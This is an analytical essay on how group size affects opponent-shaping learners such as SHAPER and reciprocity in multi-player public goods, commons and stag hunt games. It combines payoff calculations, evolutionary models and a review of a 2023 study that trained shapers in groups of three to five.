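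| Players (N) | Influence on each co-player, $m=0.6$ | Total return divided by $\eta$, $m=0.6$ | Influence on each co-player, $r=1.2$ | Total return divided by $\eta$, $r=1.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.324 | 0.54 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.324 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.135 | 0.324 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.324 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.0055 | 0.324 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Reciprocating also lowers the shaper's own payoff. If its co-players contribute at rate $q$, each unit of $s$ leads it to contribute more, at a net loss of $\delta(1-m)q$. Starting from $s=0$, it therefore learns to reciprocate only if $\eta m^2$ exceeds $(1-m)q$. At $q=0.5$ and $m=0.6$, this requires $\eta$ above 0.56, regardless of group size. With the multiplier fixed at 1.2, ten players would require $\eta$ above 30, which makes no sense for a probability confined to between 0 and 1, so the shaper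 would learn to defect along with everyone else.

The right scaling depends on the good. Knowledge that everyone can use without using it up is closer to a fixed $m$. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) instead fixes the multiplier, and attributes the difficulty of cooperation in large groups to the small effect of one person's contribution. Souly and colleagues used both scalings. Their stag hunt divides the catch by N, unlike their prisoner's dilemma. The hunt succeeds only if enough players join, and once it does, another hunter adds 2 points to everyone's payoff in a group of three but only 1.2 in a group of five. A shaper's weaker performance in the larger stag hunt could therefore be partly due to smaller stakes.

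### A shaper that contributes only if everyone else did

The shaper might do better with a stricter rule. Suppose it contributes only if all its co-players contributed in the last round. One co-player's choice then matters only when the other N−2 have all contributed. If they do so independently at rate $q$, this happens with probability $q^{N-2}$, and the co-player's gain from contributing is

$$-(1-m)+\delta m\,q^{N-2}$$

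The next table compares how much a co-player gets back for contributing under the two rules, still with $m=0.6$ and $\delta=0.9$. The co-player needs to get back more than 0.40. The last column shows the contribution rate above which the strict rule returns that much.

| Players (N) | Proportional rule | Strict rule, $q=0.5$ | Strict rule, $q=0.9$ | Minimum $q$ for the strict rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
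| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | none |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.96 |

When the others contribute 90% of the time, a lone strict shaper is enough in groups of up to four. When they contribute half the time, it is enough only in a pair. If all the co-players contribute at about the same rate, that rate rises when it starts above the minimum for that group size and falls when it starts below it. Learners with random starting policies contribute roughly half the time, so in a group of three or more the strict shaper can only sustain cooperation that something else has established. The proportional rule gives the same incentive at every contribution rate, so it doesn't need a high starting rate or benefit from one.

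A threshold between the two extremes gives more influence when contribution rates are middling. In a group of ten with $q=0.5$, if the shaper contributes when at least five of its nine co-players did, a co-player is decisive when exactly four of the other eight contribute. This happens 27% of the time, so a co-player that contributes gets back 0.15 on average. This is more than double the proportional rule's 0.06 but far short of the 0.40 needed to make contributing worthwhile. At $q=0.5$, no threshold makes contributing worthwhile in any group larger than two.

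The strict rule is also vulnerable to occasional mistakes. It works in groups of up to seven if otherwise cooperative players fail to contribute 5% of the time, and in groups of up to 31 if they fail 1% of the time. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) provides another result about keeping cooperation. It proves that the same rule is neutrally stable in a game without errors, meaning that if everybody already follows it, no rare alternative does better.

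Starting cooperation is also a problem in evolutionary models. *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games* (Kurokawa and Ihara, 2009) describes a common argument that the range of starting points leading to cooperation shrinks rapidly as groups grow, but notes that this argument rests on particular models. Takezawa reports in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'* that the result changes significantly if players respond in proportion to others' average contribution instead of using a trigger.

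### Responding to one co-player at a time

All these rules are collective responses, which reward or punish the whole group. A targeted response rewards or punishes one chosen co-player, so its effect is not divided by N−1.

Dawes cites a proof by Hamburger that a linear N-player dilemma is equivalent to playing the same two-player prisoner's dilemma against each of the others at once. In the public goods game, a player has to make the same move in all N−1 of these games. A shaper that could choose separately in each game could respond to every co-player individually. With $m=0.6$ and three players, cooperating with the shaper alone would cost a co-player 0.20, half the cost of a full contribution, and the shaper's reply would return 0.54. With ten players, the cost would fall to 0.04 and the return would still be 0.54. Even with the multiplier fixed at 1.2, the return from cooperating with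 the shaper would slightly exceed the cost at every group size.

However, the shaper would influence only the pairs it belongs to. In a group of ten it takes part in 9 of the 45 pairs, and the naive learners in the other 36 would still defect against each other.

Targeting can also help a shaper do more with a limited budget. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) describes a giving game in which a donor pays $c$ to create a benefit $b$ and shares it either among all its co-players or only among those it selects. Suppose the game repeats, with $c=1$ and $b=3$, and a shaper gives only to players who gave in the last round. A single giver gets back 2.7 after discounting, however large the group. Two givers get 1.35 each, and three get 0.90 each, less than the 1 they each paid. The shaper can start cooperation in a group of any size,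 but it can't support more than two givers without a larger budget.

Exclusion has the opposite limitation. A player who is shut out of the public good for one round after failing to contribute loses $m$ for every other contributor. At $m=0.6$ in a group of ten, that is 5.4 points if all the others contribute and nothing if none do. Exclusion is therefore much better at sustaining cooperation than at starting it. It also requires an excludable good, and a lone shaper may not have the power to exclude anyone.

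With direct transfers, the shaper pays each contributor in the following round. At $m=0.6$, a payment of just over 0.44 covers the 0.40 cost of contributing. Each contribution brings the shaper 0.60, so it gains nearly 0.20 per contribution after discounting, whatever the group size. Paying for a contribution is profitable only if $m$ is above one half. With the multiplier fixed at 1.2, $m$ falls to 0.40 with three players, and the shaper would have to spend 0.60 after discounting to gain 0.40. Transfers can still influence each co-player just as strongly as the group grows, but the shaper may no longer profit from making them. Agents that learn to make such payments are also vulnerable to second-order free-riding.

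Targeted responses require the shaper to know who did what. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, write that group interactions "tend to blur the trails of those who defect". Collective responses can work with much less information. In *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012), players stop cooperating if their payoff in the last round was negative, so they don't need to identify or even count the defectors.

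### More learners, more noise

So far, we have assumed that co-players know exactly how contributing affects their payoff. In practice they have to estimate this from experience, which is harder in a larger group. Yang and Liu (2026) measured the effect in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, using a one-step game where all the agents share one congestion cost. Each agent's gradient estimate depends on everyone's random choices, and its variance grew almost linearly with the number of agents, from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

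A co-player in the public goods game faces a larger problem, because as the group grows, the reaction it needs to detect shrinks and the noise increases. Under the proportional rule, the shaper's reaction shrinks as 1/(N−1), while the variance from the others' contributions grows as N−1. The number of rounds needed to detect the reaction therefore grows as $(N-1)^3$. A learner that sees only its own payoffs would need about 729 times as many rounds in a group of ten as in a pair. The immediate loss from contributing is much easier to detect, so the learner may well detect it first, even when reciprocity makes contributing worthwhile.

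The strict rule gives a strong signal, but rarely. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe et al., 2017) analyses a similar case in which agents get a reward only if all N choose the same correct action. If each starts by choosing at random between two actions, one sample gives a step in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten agents. Variance alone doesn't capture the difficulty, because in this example it falls as N grows, but the average signal falls faster. Lowe et al. reduce the noise by using all agents' actions to estimate each agent's value during training, but independent learners may not have that information.

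The shaper's own signal also gets noisier as the group grows. It must judge whether a change in its policy improved what its co-players learned while they are all changing. With $m$ fixed, its total return from shaping stays the same, but the random variation from $N-1$ learning processes adds up. If those variations are independent, a shaper in a group of ten needs at least nine times as many trials as a shaper in a pair to measure the same improvement.

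## Why is reciprocity harder to sustain in larger groups?

A shaper can build on any reciprocity its co-players already practise, but a lone shaper among naive learners has to supply all of it. Evolutionary theorists have long asked whether such reciprocity can survive in a group, and the standard model comes from Boyd and Richerson's *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988). According to the summary of its result in Henrich and Boyd's *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related. The difficulty comes partly from the number of players and partly from the smaller return that each contribution often brings in a larger group.

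### Reciprocators with a threshold

In this kind of model, reciprocators contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if at least $k$ of their $N-1$ co-players contributed in the previous round. Defectors never contribute. The strategy with the higher average payoff becomes more common, so the model also roughly describes learners that gradually shift towards strategies with higher payoffs.

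Suppose, as before, that contributing takes 1 from the contributor's payoff and adds $m$ to everyone's. After each round, the group plays another with probability $\delta$. Whether a player does better as a reciprocator or as a defector depends on $x$, the number of its co-players who are reciprocators:

- If $x<k$, there are too few reciprocators to keep going. A reciprocator contributes once, loses $1-m$ by doing so, and stops.
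- If $x=k$, the player's own choice decides the matter. As a reciprocator it keeps the others contributing and earns $((k+1)m-1)/(1-\delta)$ over the whole game. As a defector it earns $km$ in the first round and nothing after that.
- If $x>k$, the others carry on with or without it, so a reciprocator loses $1-m$ in every round compared with a defector.

A player therefore does better by reciprocating than by defecting only when exactly $k$ co-players reciprocate. A tolerant rule, with a low $k$, often leaves a group with more reciprocators than it needs, and defectors can then benefit without contributing. For example, in groups of ten drawn at random from a large population, with $m=0.6$, $\delta=0.9$ and $k=4$, reciprocators spread once they make up about 14% of the population but stop spreading at about 60%. At that point 83% of groups sustain cooperation, and most of those groups also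 contain defectors.

The strictest rule, $k=N-1$, allows no free-riders. When everyone else follows it, a player who defects gets 5.4 in the first round and gives up the 50 it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

A single mistake has the same effect as a defection. If one player accidentally fails to contribute, all the others withhold in the next round, while that player contributes because everyone else just did. In the round after that, nobody contributes. Two players using tit-for-tat would instead take turns defecting. If each player makes such a mistake 1% of the time, the first one comes on average after about 50 rounds in a pair, 10 in a group of ten and fewer than two in a group of a hundred.

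*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (2014) considers a rule that can recover from mistakes. An all-or-none player contributes if everyone contributed in the last round or if no one did. After a slip, everyone withholds for one round and then contributes again. A permanent defector can exploit this, though, because the others contribute every second round. Without discounting, a group of all-or-none players resists such a defector only if $m(N+1)$ exceeds 2. At $m=0.6$ that holds in any group of three or more, but if the multiplier $r=Nm$ stays at 1.2 instead, it does not hold for any group size.

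### How common must reciprocators be before they spread?

Like a lone strict shaper, strict reciprocators are much better at sustaining cooperation than at starting it. If a fraction $p$ of the population reciprocates and groups form at random, strict reciprocators do better than defectors only when

$$p^{N-1} > \frac{(1-m)(1-\delta)}{\delta(Nm-1)}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that all of a player's co-players are reciprocators, which falls very quickly as $N$ rises. At a fixed $m$, the right-hand side also falls, because a larger group gains more from cooperating, but it falls much more slowly.

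Players can also reciprocate by adjusting how much they give, instead of using a threshold. Takezawa and Price (2010) study this continuous reciprocity in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*. In the simplest version, each player starts by contributing fully and then matches the others' average contribution. The next table compares this rule with the threshold rule in the same game, with $\delta=0.9$ and no mistakes. For each rule, it gives the share of reciprocators a population needs before reciprocity spreads.

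| Players (N) | Strict rule, $m=0.6$ | Matching the average, $m=0.6$ | Strict rule, $r=1.2$ | Matching the average, $r=1.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 24% | 23% | 58% | 76% |
| 5 | 39% | 33% | 81% | never |
| 10 | 59% | 40% | 92% | never |
| 50 | 88% | 44% | 99% | never |

The $m=0.6$ columns isolate the effect of N. The effect is large under the strict rule, but if players match the average, the requirement levels off at about 44% as the group grows. This supports Takezawa's claim that the bleak result depends a good deal on the choice of a trigger rule.

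Reciprocity does much worse in the $r=1.2$ columns, where the return per contribution falls as the group grows. With four or more players, matching the average fails to deter defection, because players who match cut their contributions only gradually when one member defects. In a group of ten, a defector collects 5.4 over the game, compared with 2 if it keeps cooperating.

Longer games help reciprocity much more in pairs than in larger groups. If games last 100 rounds on average instead of ten, the strict rule at $m=0.6$ needs only 2% reciprocators in a pair, but still 45% in a group of ten. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (2015) also found in simulations that the success of zero-determinant strategies depends critically on group size.

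### Grouping reciprocators together

Rare reciprocators could still spread if they tended to be in the same groups. Biologists call this assortment and measure it by relatedness, $R$. For a rare strategy, $R$ is the chance that a given co-player follows it too.

Suppose each co-player is independently a reciprocator with probability $R$. With a multiplier of 1.2 and an average of ten rounds, strict reciprocators can invade a population of defectors if $R$ is above about 0.17 in pairs or 0.72 in groups of ten. Raising the average to 100 rounds lowers these thresholds to 0.02 and 0.61. Full siblings have an $R$ of 0.5, so even they would not be related closely enough for strict reciprocators to invade in groups of ten.

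Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, argue that the independence assumption makes this look harder than it is. Relatives cluster, because members of a group often share ancestors who lived there. If one co-player turns out to be a reciprocator, the rest are more likely to be reciprocators as well. In their model of large groups linked by migration, the share of reciprocators around a rare reciprocator follows a beta distribution. The chance that this share reaches a threshold $\theta$ is

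$$(1-\theta)^{1/R-1}$$

With relatedness $R=0.1$, a rare reciprocator has a 13% chance of being in a group where at least 20% of the other members are also reciprocators, however large the group. If each of the others independently had a 10% chance of being a reciprocator, the figure would be 0.2% in a group of about a hundred. Reciprocators that tolerate many defectors can therefore spread at modest relatedness. If they need 90% of the others to be reciprocators, the chance drops to one in a billion.

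A group can tolerate non-contributors only if the good is productive enough that contributors at the threshold still get back more than they give. If 20% of a group contributes, this requires a multiplier above 5. With a multiplier of 1.2, the threshold has to be at least 83%, and at $R=0.1$ the chance of reaching it is about one in ten million.

Assortment helps by putting more reciprocators in a group. It does nothing to let them respond to one particular defector.

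### Making responses targeted again

Adding pairwise games within the group lets players respond to specific individuals again. *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks et al., 2016) tested this with human subjects in groups averaging 39 people. Participants were arranged in a circle, and after each round of a public goods game, each played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. They cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the public good. Low contributors later gave more if both neighbours had defected against them.

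This arrangement needs few relationships. A group of 39 contains 741 possible pairs, but the circle uses only 39 of them. Each person answers to two neighbours, however large the circle is. Those neighbours must be able to see what the person contributed and care enough to act on it.

If players meet at random instead, those in larger groups wait longer before they can reciprocate. Suppose a player meets one randomly chosen co-player at each step and has a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A favour returned at the next meeting with the same co-player is worth 0.9 of its full value in a pair, 0.5 in a group of ten and 0.08 in a group of a hundred. Players can still direct their response at the right co-player, but in a large group the delay removes most of its value.

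In the experiment reported in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (2024), participants played a prisoner's dilemma on each trial with a random member of their group. New partners joined occasionally, and after about 20% of trials each player could exclude the other from their group. Participants copied their partner's previous choice 70% of the time. In larger groups they copied less but cooperated more, though both effects were small (regression coefficients of −0.06 and 0.11). Cooperation can evidently rise while reciprocity weakens, so a high rate of cooperation is poor evidence that players are responding to one another.

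Excluding a partner is a targeted response that doesn't depend on meeting that partner again. Reputation also gets around the delay before two players meet again, because third parties can reward or punish a player for how it treated others, but this requires reliable information about who did what. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, finds that reputation and direct reciprocity persist side by side at intermediate group sizes.

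Group size affects all of these mechanisms. In *When is bigger better?*, Powers and Lehmann (2016) criticize theorists for often proposing mechanisms for large-scale cooperation that would quickly stop working as groups grew. The neighbour design comes closest to avoiding this objection because it keeps the number of partners fixed.

### Why larger groups do not always contribute less

If reciprocity were the only reason to contribute, contributions should fall in larger groups. Experiments with human subjects don't show a consistent fall. Isaac and Walker (1988) found that contributions fell when $m$ shrank as the group grew. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested much larger groups and found that they contributed no less than small groups with the same $m$.

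Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in the public goods game and less in the N-person prisoner's dilemma. Each group played only once, so nobody could reward or punish anyone later. Reciprocity therefore can't explain why larger groups cooperated more in the public goods game.

The payoffs suggest a simple explanation. With $m$ fixed at 0.6, a contribution has a net cost of 0.4 at any group size, but it gives the others a total of 0.6 in a pair, 5.4 in a group of ten and 59.4 in a group of a hundred. Anyone who cares at all about the others therefore has more reason to contribute in a larger group. Two contributors are also enough for each to come out ahead, whatever the group size. With the multiplier fixed at 1.2, a contribution never gives the others more than 1.2 in total, and more than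 five-sixths of the group must contribute before contributors come out ahead. Many real goods lie between these cases, with new members adding a lot to a contribution's total benefit at first and very little later.

Repeated games leave room for reciprocity, and many people reciprocate. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a meta-analysis that classed 61.3% of subjects as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on those of others, and 19.2% as free-riders. If groups form at random from such a population, 43% of groups of four contain no free-rider, but only 12% of groups of ten do. A strict reciprocator, who stops cooperating when anyone free-rides, would therefore stop in most of the larger groups.

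The 61.3% is well above the 44% that matching the average requires at $m=0.6$. Even so, average contributions in these experiments usually start well above zero and then decline. One likely reason is that many conditional cooperators don't fully match what others give. In one classification that Hausladen and colleagues list, 38.8% of subjects matched others roughly one for one, while 18.9% responded less than proportionally. The effect of imperfect matching compounds over rounds. If everyone gave 90% of the previous round's average, contributions would fall to about a third of their starting level within ten rounds.

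Hausladen and colleagues also analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants and identified 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who often move back and forth between cooperative and selfish intentions. Their defections tend to be brief, so patience can prevent a needless breakdown in cooperation. A random group of ten would include at least one Switcher 91% of the time, so strict reciprocity would have difficulty sustaining cooperation even without committed free-riders. These data come from people, and artificial learners may not vary in the same way.

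### Naive learners at different group sizes

For simple learners without reciprocity, the effect of N can be worked out exactly. Foster and colleagues analyse players who compare their payoff with what they would have got from the other action, and usually switch if the alternative is better. When all players are alike and contribute one unit each, the long-run probability that a player contributes is

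$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(1-r/N)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how sensitive players are to payoff differences. (This leaves out random switching.) N appears only in the ratio $r/N$, which is $m$. If $m$ stays the same, group size has no effect whatsoever. With $\beta=5$ and $m=0.6$, players contribute 12% of the time in a pair and 12% of the time in a group of a thousand. With $r$ fixed at 1.2, the rate falls from 12% in a pair to 5% in a group of three and 1% in a group of ten.

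These players don't remember earlier rounds, so they are a useful baseline. If learners with memory cooperate less in larger groups at the same $m$, the cause must be something the formula omits, such as weaker reciprocity or noisier learning.

The evidence from reinforcement learners is less clear so far. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulations with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff from each action in each situation. In one study, Q-learning agents on a grid cooperated at a much lower return per contribution than agents that copied successful neighbours. Cooperation was strongest when agents valued past experience and looked far ahead. In another study, with overlapping groups, cooperation rose in two abrupt jumps as $m$ increased, from none to a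 moderate level and then to a high one.

Both results concern the return per contribution, so they don't show what happens when $m$ stays fixed and $N$ rises. Finding out would take simulations that vary $m$ and $N$ separately, as Isaac and Walker did in experiments with people.

In such simulations, reciprocity would depend on what the agents can observe. Zheng and colleagues note that most studies of public goods games let an agent see only its own past actions. Such an agent can't respond to anyone else's contribution, so it can't reciprocate at any group size. An agent that also sees how many others contributed can respond to the group, and needs to distinguish only $2N$ situations, or 20 for ten players. To respond to every combination of individual actions, it must distinguish $2^N$ situations, which is 1,024 for ten players and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Separate pairwise games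 avoid this exponential growth because the agent needs to track only four situations for each co-player.

Exploration also disrupts reciprocity more often in larger groups. Q-learners commonly choose at random a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1% and half of the random choices are defections, all members of an otherwise cooperative group of ten will contribute in 95% of rounds, compared with only 61% for a group of a hundred. Strict reciprocators would treat each of these random defections as deliberate.

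### What a shaper inherits

A shaper influences its co-players by leading them to expect a response to their actions, so it faces the same problems as reciprocity, including dilution, delay and mistakes. Predicting the co-players' learning more accurately doesn't remove these problems.

High contributions don't necessarily help a shaper either. If agents contribute because the return is high or because they value the others' payoffs, the shaper's reactions may have no more effect on them than on committed defectors. Co-players who already reciprocate are more useful. If four of a naive learner's ten co-players already match the group's average, a single shaper can become the fifth, which is enough to make contributing worthwhile for the learner at $m=0.6$.

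Schonmann and Boyd stress that contingent strategies can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms everyone. Reciprocators who already agree on a bad convention may be as hard for a lone shaper to influence as a group of defectors.

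## What happened when shapers were trained in groups of three to five?

The main direct evidence on shaping in groups comes from one early study, which Souly and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security in December 2023. They trained SHAPER, which Khan and colleagues had tested on pairs, in groups of three, four and five on four games. A lone shaper exploited naive learners in every three-player game. It did less well in larger groups, especially in games where players benefit from cooperating only if enough of them do it. Adding shapers helped in some games but not in others.

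### How SHAPER trains

As in the two-player version, the naive learners update after every episode and SHAPER updates only after every trial. Here an episode is 100 rounds and a trial is 1,000 episodes, so each naive learner makes 1,000 updates before SHAPER makes one. Each new trial starts with untrained naive learners.

During a trial, SHAPER can adapt only through its recurrent memory, which in this study consists of 16 numbers. Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information that a shaper must remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which SHAPER needs in order to reward or punish recent moves. Context is how the co-players' behaviour has changed over earlier episodes, which indicates what they are learning.

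Khan and colleagues tested how much context helps in the two-player prisoner's dilemma by making the naive learner stop learning after two episodes. SHAPER switched to exploiting the frozen policy and averaged −0.8 per round. A version that lost its memory after every episode didn't adapt and averaged −1.25. In a group of five, SHAPER has to use the same 16 numbers to keep track of four learners at once.

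SHAPER's parameters, $\phi$, change through evolution strategies, a form of trial-and-error search. The algorithm makes $n=100$ copies of $\phi$ and adds different random noise, $\sigma\epsilon_k$, to each. Every copy plays a full trial and earns a total reward $\bar J$. In the method's basic form, the parameters then move towards the noise that went with high rewards:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi+\frac{\kappa}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar J(\phi+\sigma\epsilon_k)\,\epsilon_k$$

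Here $\kappa$ is the step size. The search needs only each trial's total reward, so it doesn't require assigning credit to individual rounds among the 100,000. Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary training was effective in their long games. However, a single update takes at least 10 million rounds of play.

To train several shapers at once, Souly and colleagues apply the same search to whole groups. They sample a population of groups, let each group play a trial against copies of the same naive learners, and base the next generation on the most successful groups. Because a shaper never plays with shapers from another group, partners evolve together and can come to depend on habits that an unfamiliar shaper wouldn't share.

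It is also unclear how far the shapers in a group compete with one another. The paper describes shapers as maximising only their own reward, but its pseudocode keeps a single reward total for the trial, and selection acts on groups. If that total combines the rewards of all shapers, they are closer to a team than to independent agents.

### The four games

The prisoner's dilemma at every group size has the same payoff steps as the three-player public goods game. One more cooperator therefore raises the group's total by 3 points with three players, 5 with four and 7 with five.

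Snowdrift is a game about a blocked road that any player can clear. Those who shovel split a fixed cost, and everyone benefits. If nobody shovels, everyone gets a low payoff, so a player who expects no help does better to shovel alone. Souly and colleagues don't give the payoffs, but their description implies that if a clear road is worth $b$ to each of $N$ players and clearing it costs $c$ in total, the group's total payoff is $Nb-c$ whether one player shovels or everybody does, and welfare falls only when nobody shovels.

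The tragedy of the commons requires a minimum number of contributors, which is two in a group of three and three in groups of four and five. Contributing costs 3 points. If enough players contribute, everyone receives 5, which leaves contributors with 2 and free-riders with 5. If too few contribute, contributors lose 3 and the others get nothing. Extra contributors add no benefit, so the group's total is highest when exactly the minimum number contribute. With three players, the total is 9 when two contribute and 6 when all three do.

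Souly and colleagues point out that this game doesn't get steadily harder as the group grows. If everyone chooses at random, five players reach the minimum 50% of the time, and four players only 31%. These figures are correct, since 16 of the 32 combinations are enough with five players, and 5 of 16 with four. However, they present these as the chances of reaching the outcome with the highest welfare, which requires exactly three contributors. Those chances are 31% with five players and 25% with four, so five still do better, but by less.

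A naive learner in the five-player game has no more reason to contribute than one in the four-player game. Its contribution matters only when exactly two of the others contribute, which happens 37.5% of the time in both games if everyone plays randomly. Contributing therefore loses the player 3 points and gains an average of 1.9, so naive learners in both games first learn not to contribute. Five players may reach the minimum of three contributors by chance more often, but they are no more likely to learn to keep reaching it.

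The stag hunt also requires a minimum number of cooperators, but its benefit grows as more players cooperate. Each player hunts either stag or hare. Each stag hunter loses 3 points and adds 6 to the catch, which the whole group shares equally if at least half of the players hunt stag.

| Stag hunters | Three players: stag / hare | Four players: stag / hare | Five players: stag / hare |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
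| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | −3 / 0 | −3 / 0 | −3 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 3 | −3 / 0 |
| 3 | 3 / – | 1.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 3.6 |
| 4 | | 3 / – | 1.8 / 4.8 |
| 5 | | | 3 / – |

The table follows the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text requires *more* than half of the players to hunt, which matters only in the four-player game. Under that rule, two hunters out of four would fail and lose 3 points each.

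In this version of the stag hunt, the group does best when everyone hunts, but any one player can do better by staying out. With three players, a player who leaves a full hunt goes from 3 points to 4, whereas in the usual two-player game nobody gains by leaving a successful hunt. The game is therefore a coordination problem until enough players hunt, and a free-rider problem after that.

### One shaper among naive learners

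Souly and colleagues first placed one shaper, either SHAPER or LOLA, in a group of naive learners and measured global welfare, rescaled to allow comparison across games. The baseline was a group of only naive learners. SHAPER produced higher welfare than LOLA in most games. It also exploited its co-players in all the three-player games, most heavily in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. In larger groups, it sometimes exploited them and sometimes scored about the same as they did.

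The advantage over naive learning shrank as the groups grew. The paper's introduction says that shaping "consistently" raised welfare, but according to the caption to the main results, both methods failed to find better outcomes than the naive baseline when there were more players. The abstract also misleadingly says that model-based methods, which include LOLA, beat naive learning. In the main text, model-free methods such as SHAPER do better in the larger groups, so the abstract's wording is probably a slip.

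SHAPER and LOLA also had different advantages. LOLA uses its co-players' parameters, whereas SHAPER has trained before evaluation with many sets of naive learners, each over a full course of learning. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which feature of SHAPER caused the difference in results.

SHAPER does better in the three-player prisoner's dilemma than simple reciprocity would predict, since a lone shaper's proportional reactions fall just short of making cooperation worthwhile there. SHAPER isn't restricted to one fixed rule, so it may be treating co-players generously while they learn to cooperate and then exploiting them, much as M-FOS does with a single naive learner. This is only a plausible explanation, because the paper doesn't analyse the strategies SHAPER learned.

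Exploitation is also less harmful to its victims in a larger group, where even heavy exploitation can leave them better off than they would have been without it. In the extreme case, the shaper always defects and the naive learners always cooperate. In a pair, the naive learner then gets 1 point less than if both defected. In a group of three, each naive learner gets 1 point more than if everyone defected, and in a group of five it gets 5 more, because the naive learners benefit from one another's cooperation. The shaper gains more than they do, 4 points in a group of three and 8 in a group of five.

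SHAPER had the most difficulty in the commons and the stag hunt. The payoffs may explain why it could handle three players but not more. When the naive learners in the three-player commons have stopped contributing, one that starts again needs only the shaper's contribution to secure the benefit. Starting again is worthwhile if the shaper contributes more than 60% of the time. In the three-player stag hunt, the shaper has to hunt more than 75% of the time.

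In the commons with four or five players, a lone shaper cannot restart cooperation in this way. The shaper and one naive learner make only two contributors, and the group needs three. Reacting to earlier rounds doesn't help, because the shaper has no reward to offer until a second naive learner also contributes. The same is true of the five-player stag hunt. In the four-player version, two hunters are enough under the appendix's formula, but they only break even, so the naive learner still gains nothing by joining. Cooperation could survive if enough naive learners were already cooperating, but their early incentives discourage them from cooperating.

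Where SHAPER couldn't exploit its co-players, it sometimes cooperated and accepted a lower reward to avoid a bad outcome for everyone. Souly and colleagues see this as promising for shared resources, since adding a more capable agent might improve the outcome even if that agent is self-interested. The payoffs support this only where the shaper's contribution can determine whether the group reaches the minimum. In the commons, a self-interested shaper gains by contributing if that brings the group to the minimum, since it then gets 2 points instead of nothing. If the others will reach the minimum without it, it does better by free-riding.

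The decline with group size is hard to attribute to group size alone, because some of the games also change as players are added. The commons requires 67% of players to contribute in a group of three, 75% in a group of four and 60% in a group of five. In the stag hunt, each hunter adds less to everyone's share as the group grows. The prisoner's dilemma is the cleanest of the four tests because its payoff steps stay the same, and SHAPER remained a strong exploiter in that game. The evidence for a general decline is therefore weaker than the evidence that lone shapers struggle when they need several others to cooperate at once.

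Souly and colleagues ran each setting with only five random seeds and report the results in figures, without a table of values. Five runs can show a large, consistent effect, such as heavy exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma. They are less informative about coordination, which may succeed in some runs and fail completely in others. If a shaper established cooperation in 20% of runs, five runs would include no successes about a third of the time.

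### Several shapers in one group

In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers, and it fell when they became the majority. Souly and colleagues attribute the fall to shapers exploiting the remaining naive learners too much. The next table shows how the payoffs can produce this, again taking the extreme case in which every shaper defects and every naive learner cooperates. It gives the players' gains compared with everyone defecting, and the share of the possible improvement in total welfare that the group achieves.

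| Players | Shapers | Gain per naive learner | Gain per shaper | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 20% |

Each additional shaper replaces a cooperator with a defector, which lowers everyone else's payoff. When only one naive learner is left, it does worse than if nobody cooperated. But a group with too few shapers may not get its naive learners to cooperate at all. The best number of shapers balances these effects, so it makes sense that a minority did best.

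The figure of a third is rough, because the closest possible mixtures in groups of three to five are one shaper in three, one in four and two in five. We can't tell from such small groups whether a group of 30 would do best with ten shapers. If a fixed number of shapers were enough to steer any group, the best share would fall as groups grew. If each naive learner needed a certain proportion of its co-players to respond to it, the best share might stay about the same.

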